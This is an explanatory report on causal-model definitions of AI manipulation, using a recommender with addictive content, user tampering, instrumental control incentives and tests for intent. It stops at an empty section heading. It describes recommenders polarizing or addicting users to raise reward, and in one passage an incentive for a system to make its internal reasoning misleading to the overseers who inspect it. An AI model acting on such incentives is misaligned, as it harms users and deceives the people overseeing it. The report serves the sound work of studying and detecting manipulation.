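# Defining manipulation of human decisions with causal models

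## The causal models the definitions use

A causal model is a mathematical description of how some things bring about others. Medical statisticians use such models to estimate a treatment's effects. Researchers in AI safety have borrowed them to define when an AI system manipulates a person. Roughly, in their definitions, a system manipulates someone when it influences what that person believes, prefers or decides because doing so serves its objective. Determining whether this is true requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

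The usual example is a recommender system, software that picks posts or videos for a user and earns a reward when the user clicks or keeps watching. It can raise its reward by finding things the user already likes, or by changing the user into someone easier to please. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans (2021) called the second possibility "user tampering" and tested it in a simulation. A standard learning algorithm recommended political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their polarized views then succeeded more often. The result is evidence that an engagement reward can teach this strategy, but the users were simple programs and the setting was far smaller than a real platform, so it cannot be used to estimate how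 often real recommenders do this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has raised the same worry about more advanced systems, which might gain reward by manipulating the people who oversee them.

Ordinary language is too imprecise to determine which of these cases count as manipulation. A user who takes up chess after a good recommendation has also changed, and the change also earns the system clicks. Adding that the system was "trying" to change the user doesn't help much. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an earlier account of manipulation describes a system as acting as if it pursued an incentive, but leaves unclear what that means. A causal model replaces that phrase with something one can calculate.

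### A recommender with three kinds of content

One small example, adapted from Ward and colleagues, illustrates nearly all the parts of these causal models. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The system sees the user's preference and shows comedy, drama or addictive content. The user always watches addictive content, watches the kind they prefer 90% of the time, depending on a random mood, and never watches the other kind. The system scores 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

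This report lowers the chance that the user watches matching content from 100% in the original example to 90%. In the original, giving people what they like and giving everyone addictive content both earn 1.0, so the objective does not favour either policy. With 90%, the addictive policy alone earns the most, 1.0 against 0.9, so a system that maximizes its reward will choose it even though the difference is small.

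Preference and mood together make four possible situations, and they fix everything else:

| Preference | Mood | Probability | If shown comedy | If shown drama | If shown addictive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | Receptive | 0.45 | Watches | Does not watch | Watches |
| Comedy | Unreceptive | 0.05 | Does not watch | Does not watch | Watches |
| Drama | Receptive | 0.45 | Does not watch | Watches | Watches |
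| Drama | Unreceptive | 0.05 | Does not watch | Does not watch | Watches |

Nothing in the table makes addictive content bad for the user. The example has no variable for whether an evening's viewing benefits the user, and "addictive" only means that people watch the content whatever their taste or mood. Any objection to the addictive policy therefore depends on a judgement from outside the model.

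### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each determined by a function of its causes and of random background factors. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under this definition, a model has four parts: the background factors, a probability distribution over them, the other variables, and one function for each of those other variables. Only the background factors are random. Once their values are set, the functions determine the values of all the other variables.

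The recommender has four variables. Let T be the user's taste, D the system's decision about what to show, H the human's response, and U the system's utility, that is, its reward. Their functions are:

- T is comedy or drama, according to a fair random draw.
- D follows whatever rule the system uses. For the moment, suppose it shows each user what they prefer, so D = T.
- H is "watch" if D is addictive content, or if D = T and the mood is receptive. Otherwise H is "not watch".
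- U is 1 if H is "watch" and 0 otherwise.

The draw behind T and the mood behind H are the background factors. A *setting*, written *e*, assigns a value to each of them, and the four rows of the table are the four settings. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the settings in which it happens. Under the rule D = T, the user watches in the two receptive rows, so the probability that the user watches is 0.9.

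Everitt and colleagues also require the background factors to be independent of one another. Here that means mood must be unrelated to taste. If drama lovers tended to come home more tired, the modeller would have to add tiredness as a variable with arrows to both.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces the function that determines a variable and leaves every other function unchanged. The simplest kind sets the variable to a constant. In Pearl's notation, do(D = comedy) means that every user gets comedy, whatever the system's original rule was. A subscript marks the variables in the altered model, so $H_d$ is the response the human would give if the decision were *d*.

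Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Under the rule D = T, users who received comedies watched them 90% of the time, but the system gave comedies only to users who prefer them. If it gave comedies to everyone, the figure would drop to 45%. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows Pearl in sorting causal questions into three levels. Answering questions about association requires only the probabilities of what people observe. Answering questions about interventions also requires knowing which variables cause which, and answering counterfactual questions requires the model's functions.

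The replacement can also be another function, in which case causal modellers call the intervention soft. Ward and colleagues use a soft intervention to describe a hypothetical human whom addictive content does not tempt. In the 90% version of the example, this person watches only when D = T and the mood is receptive. The addictive policy then earns nothing, and the system does best by showing people what they prefer, which earns 0.9. Any function is mathematically allowed, so the choice depends on the modeller's view of what the user would do without the weakness. For example, the user's actual behaviour in the table does not determine whether the untempted person should always refuse addictive content or sometimes watch it out of curiosity.

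### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the system now shows addictive content to everyone. A user who prefers comedy received it and watched. Would they have watched a comedy instead? Hammond and colleagues set out the standard calculation in three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background factors. The user's taste is comedy. That they watched reveals nothing about their mood, since people in either mood watch addictive content, so the chance of a receptive mood stays at 0.9.
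2. *Action.* Intervene: set D to comedy.
3. *Prediction.* Work out the result in the altered model with the updated probabilities. The user watches with probability 0.9.

So the same record, a comedy lover who watched addictive content, covers two kinds of case. In nine out of ten cases, the person would have watched a comedy anyway. In the tenth, they would have turned the app off, so the system caused them to keep watching. A log of what the system showed and what people watched can't separate the two kinds. The definitions of manipulation therefore rely on counterfactuals to distinguish a choice that was the user's own from one that the system produced.

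An average also hides the difference. Switching from comedy to addictive content raises viewing among comedy lovers by ten percentage points, but for each user, the switch either has no effect or determines whether they watch.

The answer also depends on which alternative the system's choice is compared with. If the system had shown drama, the comedy lover would certainly not have watched, so under this comparison the system caused every viewing of addictive content. The example doesn't include the option of showing nothing, so "what the user would have done without the system" is undefined until that option is added.

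*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines a counterfactual outcome as the result of the altered model under the same background noise. It notes that nobody can verify an estimate of this outcome directly, because nobody observes the alternative. Experiments do not fully solve this problem. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) constructs pairs of models that give the same results for every observation and every intervention but different results for counterfactuals.

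This cannot happen in the example as it stands, because the user always watches addictive content. It can happen if the user watches it only 95% of the time. In one possible model, mood is a single scale. Users in the worst 5% of moods watch nothing, those in the next 5% watch only addictive content, and the remaining 90% would watch either addictive or matching content. Then in 5 of every 95 viewings of addictive content, about 5%, the user would have refused matching content. In a second model, the 5% who refuse addictive content are in a discerning mood and would gladly watch matching content. The 10% who refuse matching content would then all watch addictive content, so the share doubles to 10 in 95. A randomized trial could not distinguish the two models, because under both of them 90% of users watch matching content and 95% watch addictive content. Whoever writes down the function for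 H has to choose between them, and that choice determines how much of the viewing is attributed to the system.

### Nested counterfactuals

A system's decision can affect its reward through several causal paths, and usually only some of them look like manipulation. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that shows a user political or apolitical posts. The post affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. It also affects clicks indirectly by influencing the user's opinions, and only this second path worries the designers.

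A *nested counterfactual* isolates a decision's effect on utility through one variable. The nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the system would get if the variable X took the value it would have had under decision *d*, while everything else, including the actual decision, stayed as it was. Its value in setting *e* is found by computing $x = X_d(e)$, the value X would have had under *d*, and then setting X to *x* in the original model, which gives $U_{X_d}(e) = U_x(e)$.

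Suppose that a user clicks exactly when the post suits their interests, and that one political post is enough to make them interested in politics. The system showed an apolitical post to a user with no political interests, and the user clicked, so U = 1. Had it shown a political post, the user would have become interested in politics and clicked on that, so $U_d$ = 1 as well. By this comparison, the decision made no difference. In the nested counterfactual, the user sees the apolitical post but has the opinions (O) that a political post would have produced. They do not click, so $U_{O_d}$ = 0. The decision therefore had an effect through opinion, which the first comparison missed because the decision's direct effect cancelled it.

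In the running example, the content affects the reward only through the human's response, so $U_{H_d}$ is the same as $U_d$. If the system follows the rule D = T and *d* is addictive content, the expected value of $U_{H_d}$ is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for U. The instrumental control incentive is based on comparisons like this. It is the property that an agent's utility depends on how its decision influences a given variable.

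### Causal influence diagrams

So far the system's rule has been one function among others. To ask what rule a reward-seeking system would adopt, the modeller has to leave that function unspecified and mark which variable the system tries to maximize. The modeller can mark it in a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. The diagram has three types of node: the agent's decisions, conventionally drawn as squares; its utilities, drawn as diamonds; and other facts about the world, drawn as circles. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it chooses. Papers such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still use essentially this form.

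In the diagram for the running example, an arrow runs from T to D because the system sees the user's taste. Arrows also run from T and D to H, and from H to U. No arrow runs from D to T, so the system cannot change what the user prefers; it can only get them to act without regard to it. Kasirzadeh and Evans had in mind influence that changes the preference itself. The definitions can cover both kinds of influence, with H or an opinion variable in place of X, but they can be used to identify influence only on variables that the modeller has included in the diagram.

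Kasirzadeh and Evans show how easily a causal diagram can leave out a variable that matters. Their first diagram contains only what the recommender's software tracks, which is the record of the user's behaviour, the recommendations and the rewards. They then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the opinions that clicks do not reveal, with an arrow into it from earlier recommendations. The arrow means that recommendations can change opinions, but they do not say how. Without that variable, the diagram cannot represent user tampering, so an analyst who relied on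 it would report no problem.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the modeller must know the causal relationships in advance, though some follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. They add that such diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. This is probably a serious restriction when modelling a person who has used an app for years.

### SCIMs and policies

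A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), is a causal influence diagram together with the functions and probabilities needed to calculate counterfactuals. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the idea in 2002 under another name. A SCIM has a function for every variable except the decision. The missing function is the agent's *policy*, π, which it uses to choose its decision based on what it observes. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

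In the running example a policy assigns one of three kinds of content to comedy lovers and one to drama lovers, which makes nine policies in all. Their expected utilities, written $E_π[U]$, follow from the table:

| Policy | Number of such policies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive content for everyone | 1 | 1.0 |
| Addictive content for one group, matching content for the other | 2 | 0.95 |
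| Matching content for everyone | 1 | 0.9 |
| Addictive content for one group, mismatched content for the other | 2 | 0.5 |
| Matching content for one group, mismatched content for the other | 2 | 0.45 |
| Mismatched content for everyone | 1 | 0 |

A policy may also randomize, but no mixture of these policies has an expected utility above 1.0. A policy is *optimal* if it has the highest expected utility, and here exactly one policy does.

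Everitt and colleagues and Ward and colleagues both consider only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long interaction. Their treatment of the human is a more serious simplification. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that influence diagrams of this sort describe a single agent in an otherwise random environment, while real systems deal with people and other agents. In the running example, H is a fixed function, so the user never notices what the app is doing or changes their habits in response.

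Hammond and colleagues extend the models to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. They distinguish interventions that the agents learn of before choosing their policies from interventions that come afterwards. In one of their examples, a firm's hiring system treats a university degree as a sign of diligence. If someone sends a worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the system treats the degree as it always did. But if the firm learns in advance that a lottery now decides who goes, the degree is no longer evidence of diligence, and the system's best policy is to offer everyone a job. Similarly, a user who finds out how a recommender picks its content might stop trusting it, and a model with a fixed H would not capture that change.

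### The world and the agent's picture of it

Ward and colleagues distinguish an objective reading of a SCIM, where it represents the world as it is, from a subjective reading, where it represents what the agent believes about the world. The best policy can differ between the two. Suppose the recommender has never tried addictive content and predicts that users would watch it half the time. In its subjective model, addictive content earns 0.5 and matching content 0.9, so the recommender gives people what they like. In the objective model, addictive content still earns 1.0.

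A designer needs the objective model to find out whether manipulation would increase the system's reward, and the subjective model to find out what the system intends, since an agent can hardly act for the sake of an effect it does not expect. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) distinguishes the two models in its notation by adding a variable that contains the agent's own model and marking which expectations come from it.

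The gap can close as the agent learns. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies an agent that does not know the true causal model, so it assigns probabilities to the possible models and revises them as it observes the effects of its interventions. If a recommender learned this way and tried addictive content on a few users, it would find that they all watched, and its policy would shift even though its objective stayed the same.

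The user also has beliefs about the app. They may assume that whatever it shows them reflects its best estimate of their taste, which is false under the addictive policy. The SCIM for the running example does not include these beliefs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) provides models in which several agents with different beliefs act in one shared reality.

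## Testing whether a system gains by influencing a person

Someone who suspects a system of manipulation can begin with a narrow question: does the system's reward depend on what it does to the person? Everitt and colleagues call this dependence an *instrumental control incentive*, because influence over the person is then an instrument for earning utility. Testing for it takes four steps:

1. Choose the human variable X. It can be an opinion, a belief, a preference or a decision.
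2. Draw the causal influence diagram.
3. Look for a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forward, from the system's decision through X to its utility. If there is no such path, there is no incentive on X and the test is over.
4. If there is a path, fill in the functions and probabilities. Then calculate whether the system's expected utility would change if X took the value it would have had under a different decision.

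The third step requires only the diagram, so a designer can do it before building anything. The fourth requires a full SCIM.

### The calculation

The calculation uses the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, the system's utility when only X is set as it would be under another decision *d*. Let *c* be the decision context, that is, whatever the system observes before choosing. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in context *c* if, for every optimal policy π*,

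$$E_{π^*}[U_{X_d} \mid c] \neq E_{π^*}[U \mid c]$$

This formula leaves open which alternative *d* to use. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, is more explicit. For each optimal policy, it requires only one alternative decision that makes a difference in one context that can occur.

Suppose a user of the example recommender prefers drama. The only optimal policy is to show addictive content, which this user always watches, so the expected utility is 1. If the system still shows addictive content but the user responds as they would have responded to a comedy, H is "not watch" and the utility is 0, because a drama lover never watches comedies. Since the utility changes, the system has an incentive on H.

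If addictive content is no longer an option, the best policy shows the user drama, which they watch 90% of the time, for a utility of 0.9. With H set as it would be under comedy, the utility is again 0. The incentive therefore remains, even though the system only gives people what they like.

The test is therefore positive for useful service as well as for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it did not act on it. For this reason, Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to proposals that count all intentional influence as manipulation. Almost any AI system that deals with people influences them, and people can ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

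The size of the difference doesn't separate the two systems either, since 1 against 0 and 0.9 against 0 are nearly the same. A different choice of *d* does separate them. If the alternative is drama, the comparison is 1 against 0.9 for the system with addictive content and 0.9 against 0.9 for the system without it. But the definition counts any alternative that makes a difference. To restrict it to matching content, someone would have to decide that matching content is the acceptable thing to show, and that decision can't be derived from the model.

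The formula requires only that the two expectations differ, in either direction. Suppose an app can show an advert that earns it 3 but annoys the user, and an annoyed user costs it 1. Showing the advert is optimal, because it earns the app 2 overall, while showing nothing earns 0. If the advert stayed but the user's mood were what it would have been without it, the app would earn 3. Since 3 differs from 2, the app has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood, even though it loses money by annoying the user. An analyst who wants to know whether a system gains from an influence should therefore check the sign of the difference. The definition excludes side effects only if they don't affect the utility at all, as would be the case here if the user's annoyance cost the app nothing.

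The word "every" also matters, because there is an incentive on H only if every optimal policy meets the condition. Suppose the recommender could also earn 1 by faking the view count. Either faking the count or showing addictive content would then be optimal. Under the faking policy, the user's response makes no difference to the reward, so that policy fails the condition and there is no incentive on H. But training could still produce the other policy, which earns its reward entirely through the user. Finding no incentive therefore shows only that the system could do equally well without influencing the user.

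In Pearl's terminology, this comparison measures a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so could affect test results directly, because students can watch the recording, and indirectly, because fewer students attend. The natural indirect effect is the difference between the actual test results and the results if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell to what it would have been with the lecture online. An instrumental control incentive exists when, under every optimal policy, at least one alternative decision has a nonzero natural indirect effect on the agent's utility.

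### The path criterion

A designer often knows which variables affect which without knowing the functions that relate them. For this situation, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision D *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces the incentive.

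The first half of the proof shows soundness. Suppose there is no such path. Then either no path leads from D to X, or no path leads from X to the utility. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the system decides, so $X_d(e) = X(e)$ in every setting *e*. In the second case, changing X doesn't change the utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}(e) = U(e)$ in every setting, so the expectations are equal.

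To show that the test is complete, suppose there is a path from the decision through X to the utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. This model has the incentive, so the diagram admits it. No test based on the diagram alone can correctly rule out more incentives than this one, because any test that ruled out the incentive for a variable on such a path would be wrong for this model.

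A missing path is more reassuring than a calculation that shows no incentive, because the soundness argument holds for any policy, optimal or not. If the diagram has no path from D through H to U, no policy can earn its reward through the user. In the example with the fake view count, there is no calculated incentive on H, but the diagram still contains that path, and a system that chose addictive content would still earn its reward through the user.

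Even if the diagram does contain a path, the system may still have nothing to gain by influencing the person. Suppose a recommender can shift a user's political opinions from 3 to at most 5 on a ten-point scale, but opinions affect clicks only above 8. The diagram includes arrows from recommendations to opinions and from opinions to clicks, because each can affect the next, but the system can't shift anyone's opinions far enough to gain from it. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows one.

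This incentive differs from an older concept, *value of control*, because it requires the path to start at the decision. A variable has value of control if the agent would benefit from being able to set it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no means of bringing that about. In the recommender example, suppose the modeller makes mood a separate node, with an arrow into H, and removes addictive content. The system would benefit from making every user receptive, because its utility would rise from 0.9 to 1.0. But no arrow runs from D to mood, so there is no instrumental control incentive on mood. If what people watch also affects their mood, the modeller has left out an arrow, and adding it creates a path from D to mood.

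### Choosing the nodes and arrows

Every step after the second depends on the causal diagram, and data on the system's decisions and the utility it received may not reveal a mistake in the diagram. Carey gives a minimal example with a decision D that is 0 or 1. In the first model, W = D and the utility is U = W + D, so arrows run to U from both W and D. In the second, W = D again but U = 2D, so no arrow runs from W to U. The two models produce the same values of D, W and U under any policy. In the first, the best decision gives a utility of 2, and setting W to the value it would have if D were 0 reduces this to 1, so there is an incentive on W. In the second, there is no such incentive because changing W does not affect the utility.

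If W is a user's opinion, experiments that vary only the recommendations cannot distinguish these two models. Someone would have to change users' opinions by other means, while holding the recommendations fixed, and see whether clicks changed. Such an experiment would be difficult on a real platform and would raise its own ethical questions.

The diagram that Kasirzadeh and Evans use for user tampering shows what an added node can reveal. At each time step, the recommender reads the record of the user's past behaviour (S), makes a recommendation (A) and receives a reward (R) that depends on how the record changes. Once they add the node for the user's hidden opinions, θ, there is a path

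$$A_1 \to \theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_2$$

The first recommendation changes the user's opinions at the second step, which affect how the user responds to the second recommendation. The third record contains that response and determines the second reward. The path does not reach the first reward, $R_1$, which depends only on the first two records. So if the designers trained the recommender for immediate reward alone, it would have no incentive to influence the user's opinions under the path criterion.

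Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, argue instead that the incentive exists even in a single step, though it is stronger over longer interactions. People normally read a social media post before deciding whether to "like" it, so the post can affect their emotions before they give feedback. The two analyses are compatible because Kasirzadeh and Evans consider opinions that change after the click, while Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider emotions that change before it. Carroll and colleagues add that a recommender can't get anyone addicted in one step, so for addiction the relevant path must span many steps. An analyst therefore has to choose a time scale as well as a variable, since a diagram that is too coarse can leave out a brief influence on mood.

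#### Separating one state of mind from another

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably and put them all in one node. This is convenient for detecting influence but doesn't help an analyst judge it. Suppose someone takes up chess after a recommender shows them chess videos. They may have come to like chess, or they may have liked it all along but wrongly believed it was dull. An analyst who worries about changed preferences but welcomes corrected beliefs needs a separate node for each, and must decide which one the videos affected.

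Splitting a node can also make an incentive disappear from the calculation. Suppose a decision of 1 gives the user both a false belief and an anxious mood, a decision of 0 gives them neither, and either the belief or the mood is enough to make them click. The system chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If only the belief were set to its value under 0, the anxious mood would still produce the click, so there is no incentive on the belief. The same is true of the mood. Yet the system gets all its utility by influencing this person. Carey solves the problem by extending the definition from single variables to sets. When the belief and the mood are both set to their values under 0, the utility falls to 0, but the analyst has to think of testing them together.

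Carey and colleagues similarly warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable has practical value only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a system with no incentive on a user's opinions might still have one on which accounts the user follows. If the recommendations that change what people follow also change what they think, the system will behave much as if it had an incentive on opinions.

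Carroll and colleagues raise a more general objection about *ontology*, meaning which objects exist and could therefore serve as nodes. Drawing a causal influence diagram requires clean boundaries between a person's preferences, their beliefs and the AI system, but the system's internal representation of the world may not contain them. Human concepts also change, as they have after major scientific discoveries. If a system plans with concepts unlike ours, its plans may not appear to involve influencing anyone's mind, even if they have that effect. Translating between its concepts and ours could be infeasible or even impossible.

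There is some evidence that researchers can find familiar concepts inside trained systems. Agents trained to play capture-the-flag had patterns of neural activation that corresponded to the status of the flag, and language models trained only on transcripts of a board game seemed to represent the state of the board. These are favourable cases, because researchers can check what they find against the actual state of the flag or board. They have no such record of what separates a person's beliefs from their preferences.

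The part of the objection about the machine's concepts is probably less of a problem for the incentive test than for attempts to work out what a system intends, because the incentive depends on what raises the reward. If anxious users click more, training can favour posts that make people anxious whether or not the system represents anxiety. The part about human concepts applies in full, since the analyst must name the variable X before starting the test.

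### Deciding which parts are agents

The modeller also has to decide which node is the decision and which is the utility. Carey shows that the same physical system can have an incentive in one diagram and lack it in another. His example is Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the reward each action will bring in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In one diagram, the whole program is the agent. Its action affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward, so a path runs from the action to the reward through the next state. In the other, the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate. Its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on the path.

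If the next state is a user's opinion, the first diagram admits an incentive to change it and the second does not, even though the program and its effect on the user are the same, and that effect is just as tuned to the reward. A company could therefore conclude that its recommender has no such incentive by redrawing the diagram, without changing the code.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to replace such choices with experiments. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose by a different rule if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

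The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right reaches the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. The mouse's direction is a decision because the mouse starts going left if the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this.

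To find out what the mouse's decision is for, the experimenter cuts causal links one at a time. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. There is no link to cut after getting the cheese, so the mouse continues to adapt to changes in where the cheese is. The algorithm therefore marks getting the cheese as a utility.

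To apply this method to machine learning, the modeller has to decide whether to include the training process. A trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent by this definition, because it will not adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because retraining would then produce a different policy. This is a reason to prefer Carey's first diagram of the Q-learner, because retraining would change what the program does if the next state affected reward differently. Carey is more cautious, since the result still depends on which quantities the modeller treats as variables and which as the mechanisms connecting them.

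Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to a system whose overseers inspect its neural network and base their feedback partly on what they find. If the overseers rewarded different things, training would change the network's internals but not the way those internals produce behaviour. By the adaptation test, the internals are therefore the decision. The overseers' interpretation depends directly on the internals, so a path runs from the decision through the interpretation to the feedback. The diagram therefore allows for an incentive to make the network's reasoning misleading to the people who inspect it. An analyst who labelled the behaviour as the decision, as might seem natural, would find no path through the interpretation.

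#### The human as mechanism or decision-maker

Kenton and colleagues expect the adaptation test to classify humans reliably as agents, since people usually change their behaviour when someone tells them that its consequences have changed. But Kenton and colleagues add that humans can be nearly perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

For the recommender, an experimenter could tell users that every addictive video they watch will reduce the number of comedies and dramas they see later. If users then watched fewer addictive videos, H would be a decision with its own utility. If they did not, treating H as a fixed function would describe them well, at least for this kind of content. But a null result would be hard to interpret, because users might not have believed the message or cared enough about the loss. The proof that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram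 also depends on every agent choosing optimally in every situation, which people don't do. Without that assumption, the algorithm may label ordinary variables as decisions.

Researchers often deliberately treat the human as a fixed mechanism. In his analysis of shutdown, Carey represents a person's request to turn a system off as an ordinary variable, which allows for any pattern of behaviour, including irrational ones. With a decision node, the modeller would have to assume some theory of how well the person chooses.

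In the running example, this choice changes what the system does but not whether it has an incentive. Suppose addictive content does users more harm than good, and they therefore refuse it. The system then does best by showing people what they prefer. For a drama lover, the comparison is 0.9 against 0, so there is still an incentive on H, but the system now gains from H by pleasing the user. In other cases, the choice could change whether there is an incentive. Carey points out that if the other party is a strategic agent, its behaviour is no longer arbitrary, which could rule out incentives that the single-agent criterion allows. Strategic behaviour could also create incentives that the single-agent diagram doesn't show. A user who knows how a recommender works may respond to its policy as a whole, and no arrow from a single recommendation represents that.

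### Repeated decisions and the size of the effect

The definition covers one decision, while most recommenders make thousands. Carey illustrates the difficulty with a combination lock that opens only on 9, 9. The second digit matters only if the first is 9, so whether there is an incentive on the second digit depends on the first. Whether a system gains from influencing someone now can likewise depend on what it does later. If the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation had polarized people and then shown them gardening videos, it would have gained nothing from polarizing them.

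Carey distinguishes four versions of the incentive for such cases, depending on whether it must hold for all policies at the other decisions or only some, and whether those policies must be optimal. The path criterion can still rule out all four if the analyst treats the other decisions as ordinary variables.

The criterion can't show how strong an incentive is. A diagram has the same arrows whether manipulating users would raise a company's revenue by half or by a thousandth of a percent. Carey considers this an obstacle to using the concept in practice, because much of what matters for safety depends on how strongly one variable responds to another. The strength is also hard to estimate from data because the nested counterfactual combines the actual decision with a response to a different one, and no experiment can produce both at once without further assumptions. He also notes that some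 situations don't fit a fixed diagram, because what causes what depends on earlier events. A tree of possible histories would represent them better.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, offer a way to measure how much of an action's effect passes through other decision-makers. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override each recommendation. Suppose the system recommended treatment C and the patient died, and that recommending E would probably have saved them. E may be the better treatment, or it may have led the clinician to act differently. To find out how much of the benefit would have come through the clinician, they compare three versions of events:

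- In the first, the system recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
- In the second, which actually happened, the system recommends C.
- In the third, the system takes the same actions as in the second, but the clinician takes the actions they would have taken in the first.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. Simply blocking some of the causal paths in the diagram can give a misleading value. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient becomes critical. Treatment E might change whether the patient becomes critical, and so whether the clinician steps in. The most obvious way of blocking paths removes this influence and always gives an effect of zero. Reopening the blocked link can wrongly give a positive effect even if the clinician never overrides anything.

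In their simulation, they took cases in which treatment had failed and looked for single actions that would have given at least an 80% chance of success. Even with a clinician who placed considerable trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Most of the benefit of those actions would have come from what the clinician did next. This shows that an effect that appears to come from a system's action can come largely from someone's reaction to it. The clinician was a trained program, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate how real doctors respond to AI advice.

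The measure could quantify a system's influence over a person, since the outcome can be the system's own reward. It doesn't identify which policies are optimal, so it is suited to examining what a system has done rather than what its objective encourages. It also requires an assumption about individuals. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the random factor behind each variable works in a consistent direction, so a higher value that makes someone more likely to accept one option never makes them less likely to accept another. For the recommender whose users sometimes refuse even addictive content, this would favour the model in which mood is a single scale and exclude the one in which users who refuse addictive content are the ones who would gladly watch something that matches their taste. When Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately used the wrong ordering in another simulation, the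 errors were often large.

### Incentives that systems do not act on

The definition describes optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. Carroll and colleagues note that a system might never act on an incentive because it has too little data, training, or capacity, or because its training process settles on a strategy that is good but not the best. An incentive also depends on how much the system can influence people. A system whose outputs hardly affect anyone may gain nothing by trying to influence them, but the same objective can create an incentive once the system becomes more persuasive.

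A system can also manipulate people without any incentive to do so. Language models learn from novels and internet posts that contain a great deal of manipulation, and they can imitate it when a prompt calls for it, even if they get no reward for doing so. An analysis of the objective alone would miss this, so Carroll and colleagues argue for examining the whole training setup, including the data. They still expect incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. There is some evidence for this from real platforms, where companies have had to intervene to demote clickbait and angry posts. Their recommenders may have learned that such posts get clicks, but it is also possible that publishers simply learned to produce more of them.

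## Testing whether the influence is intended

Carroll and colleagues treat intent as a separate element of manipulation because the incentive test doesn't show which policy a system actually follows, or which of that policy's effects were the reason for it. Testing for intent would pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. A network with random weights could, by an enormous fluke, behave exactly like a skilled manipulator, and the researchers want to distinguish that from a systematic pattern aimed at some result.

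*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) notes that causal inference could uncover all of an action's effects without showing which one was the reason for the action. Causal definitions of intention identify the reason using a counterfactual. Suppose an outcome were guaranteed whatever the agent did. If the agent would then be just as well off with some other policy, the outcome was a reason for the policy it chose. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

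This test and the incentive test can give different answers. The app that earns 3 from an advert, and loses 1 because the advert annoys the user, has an incentive on the user's mood. But if the user were guaranteed to be annoyed, the app would earn 2 by showing the advert and −1 by showing nothing. It would still show the advert, so it does not intend the annoyance. The recommender that can earn 1 by faking the view count has no incentive on the user's response, because one of its optimal policies ignores the user. But if it does show addictive content, it intends some users to watch, at least compared with a policy of showing people what they like.

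### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's two definitions

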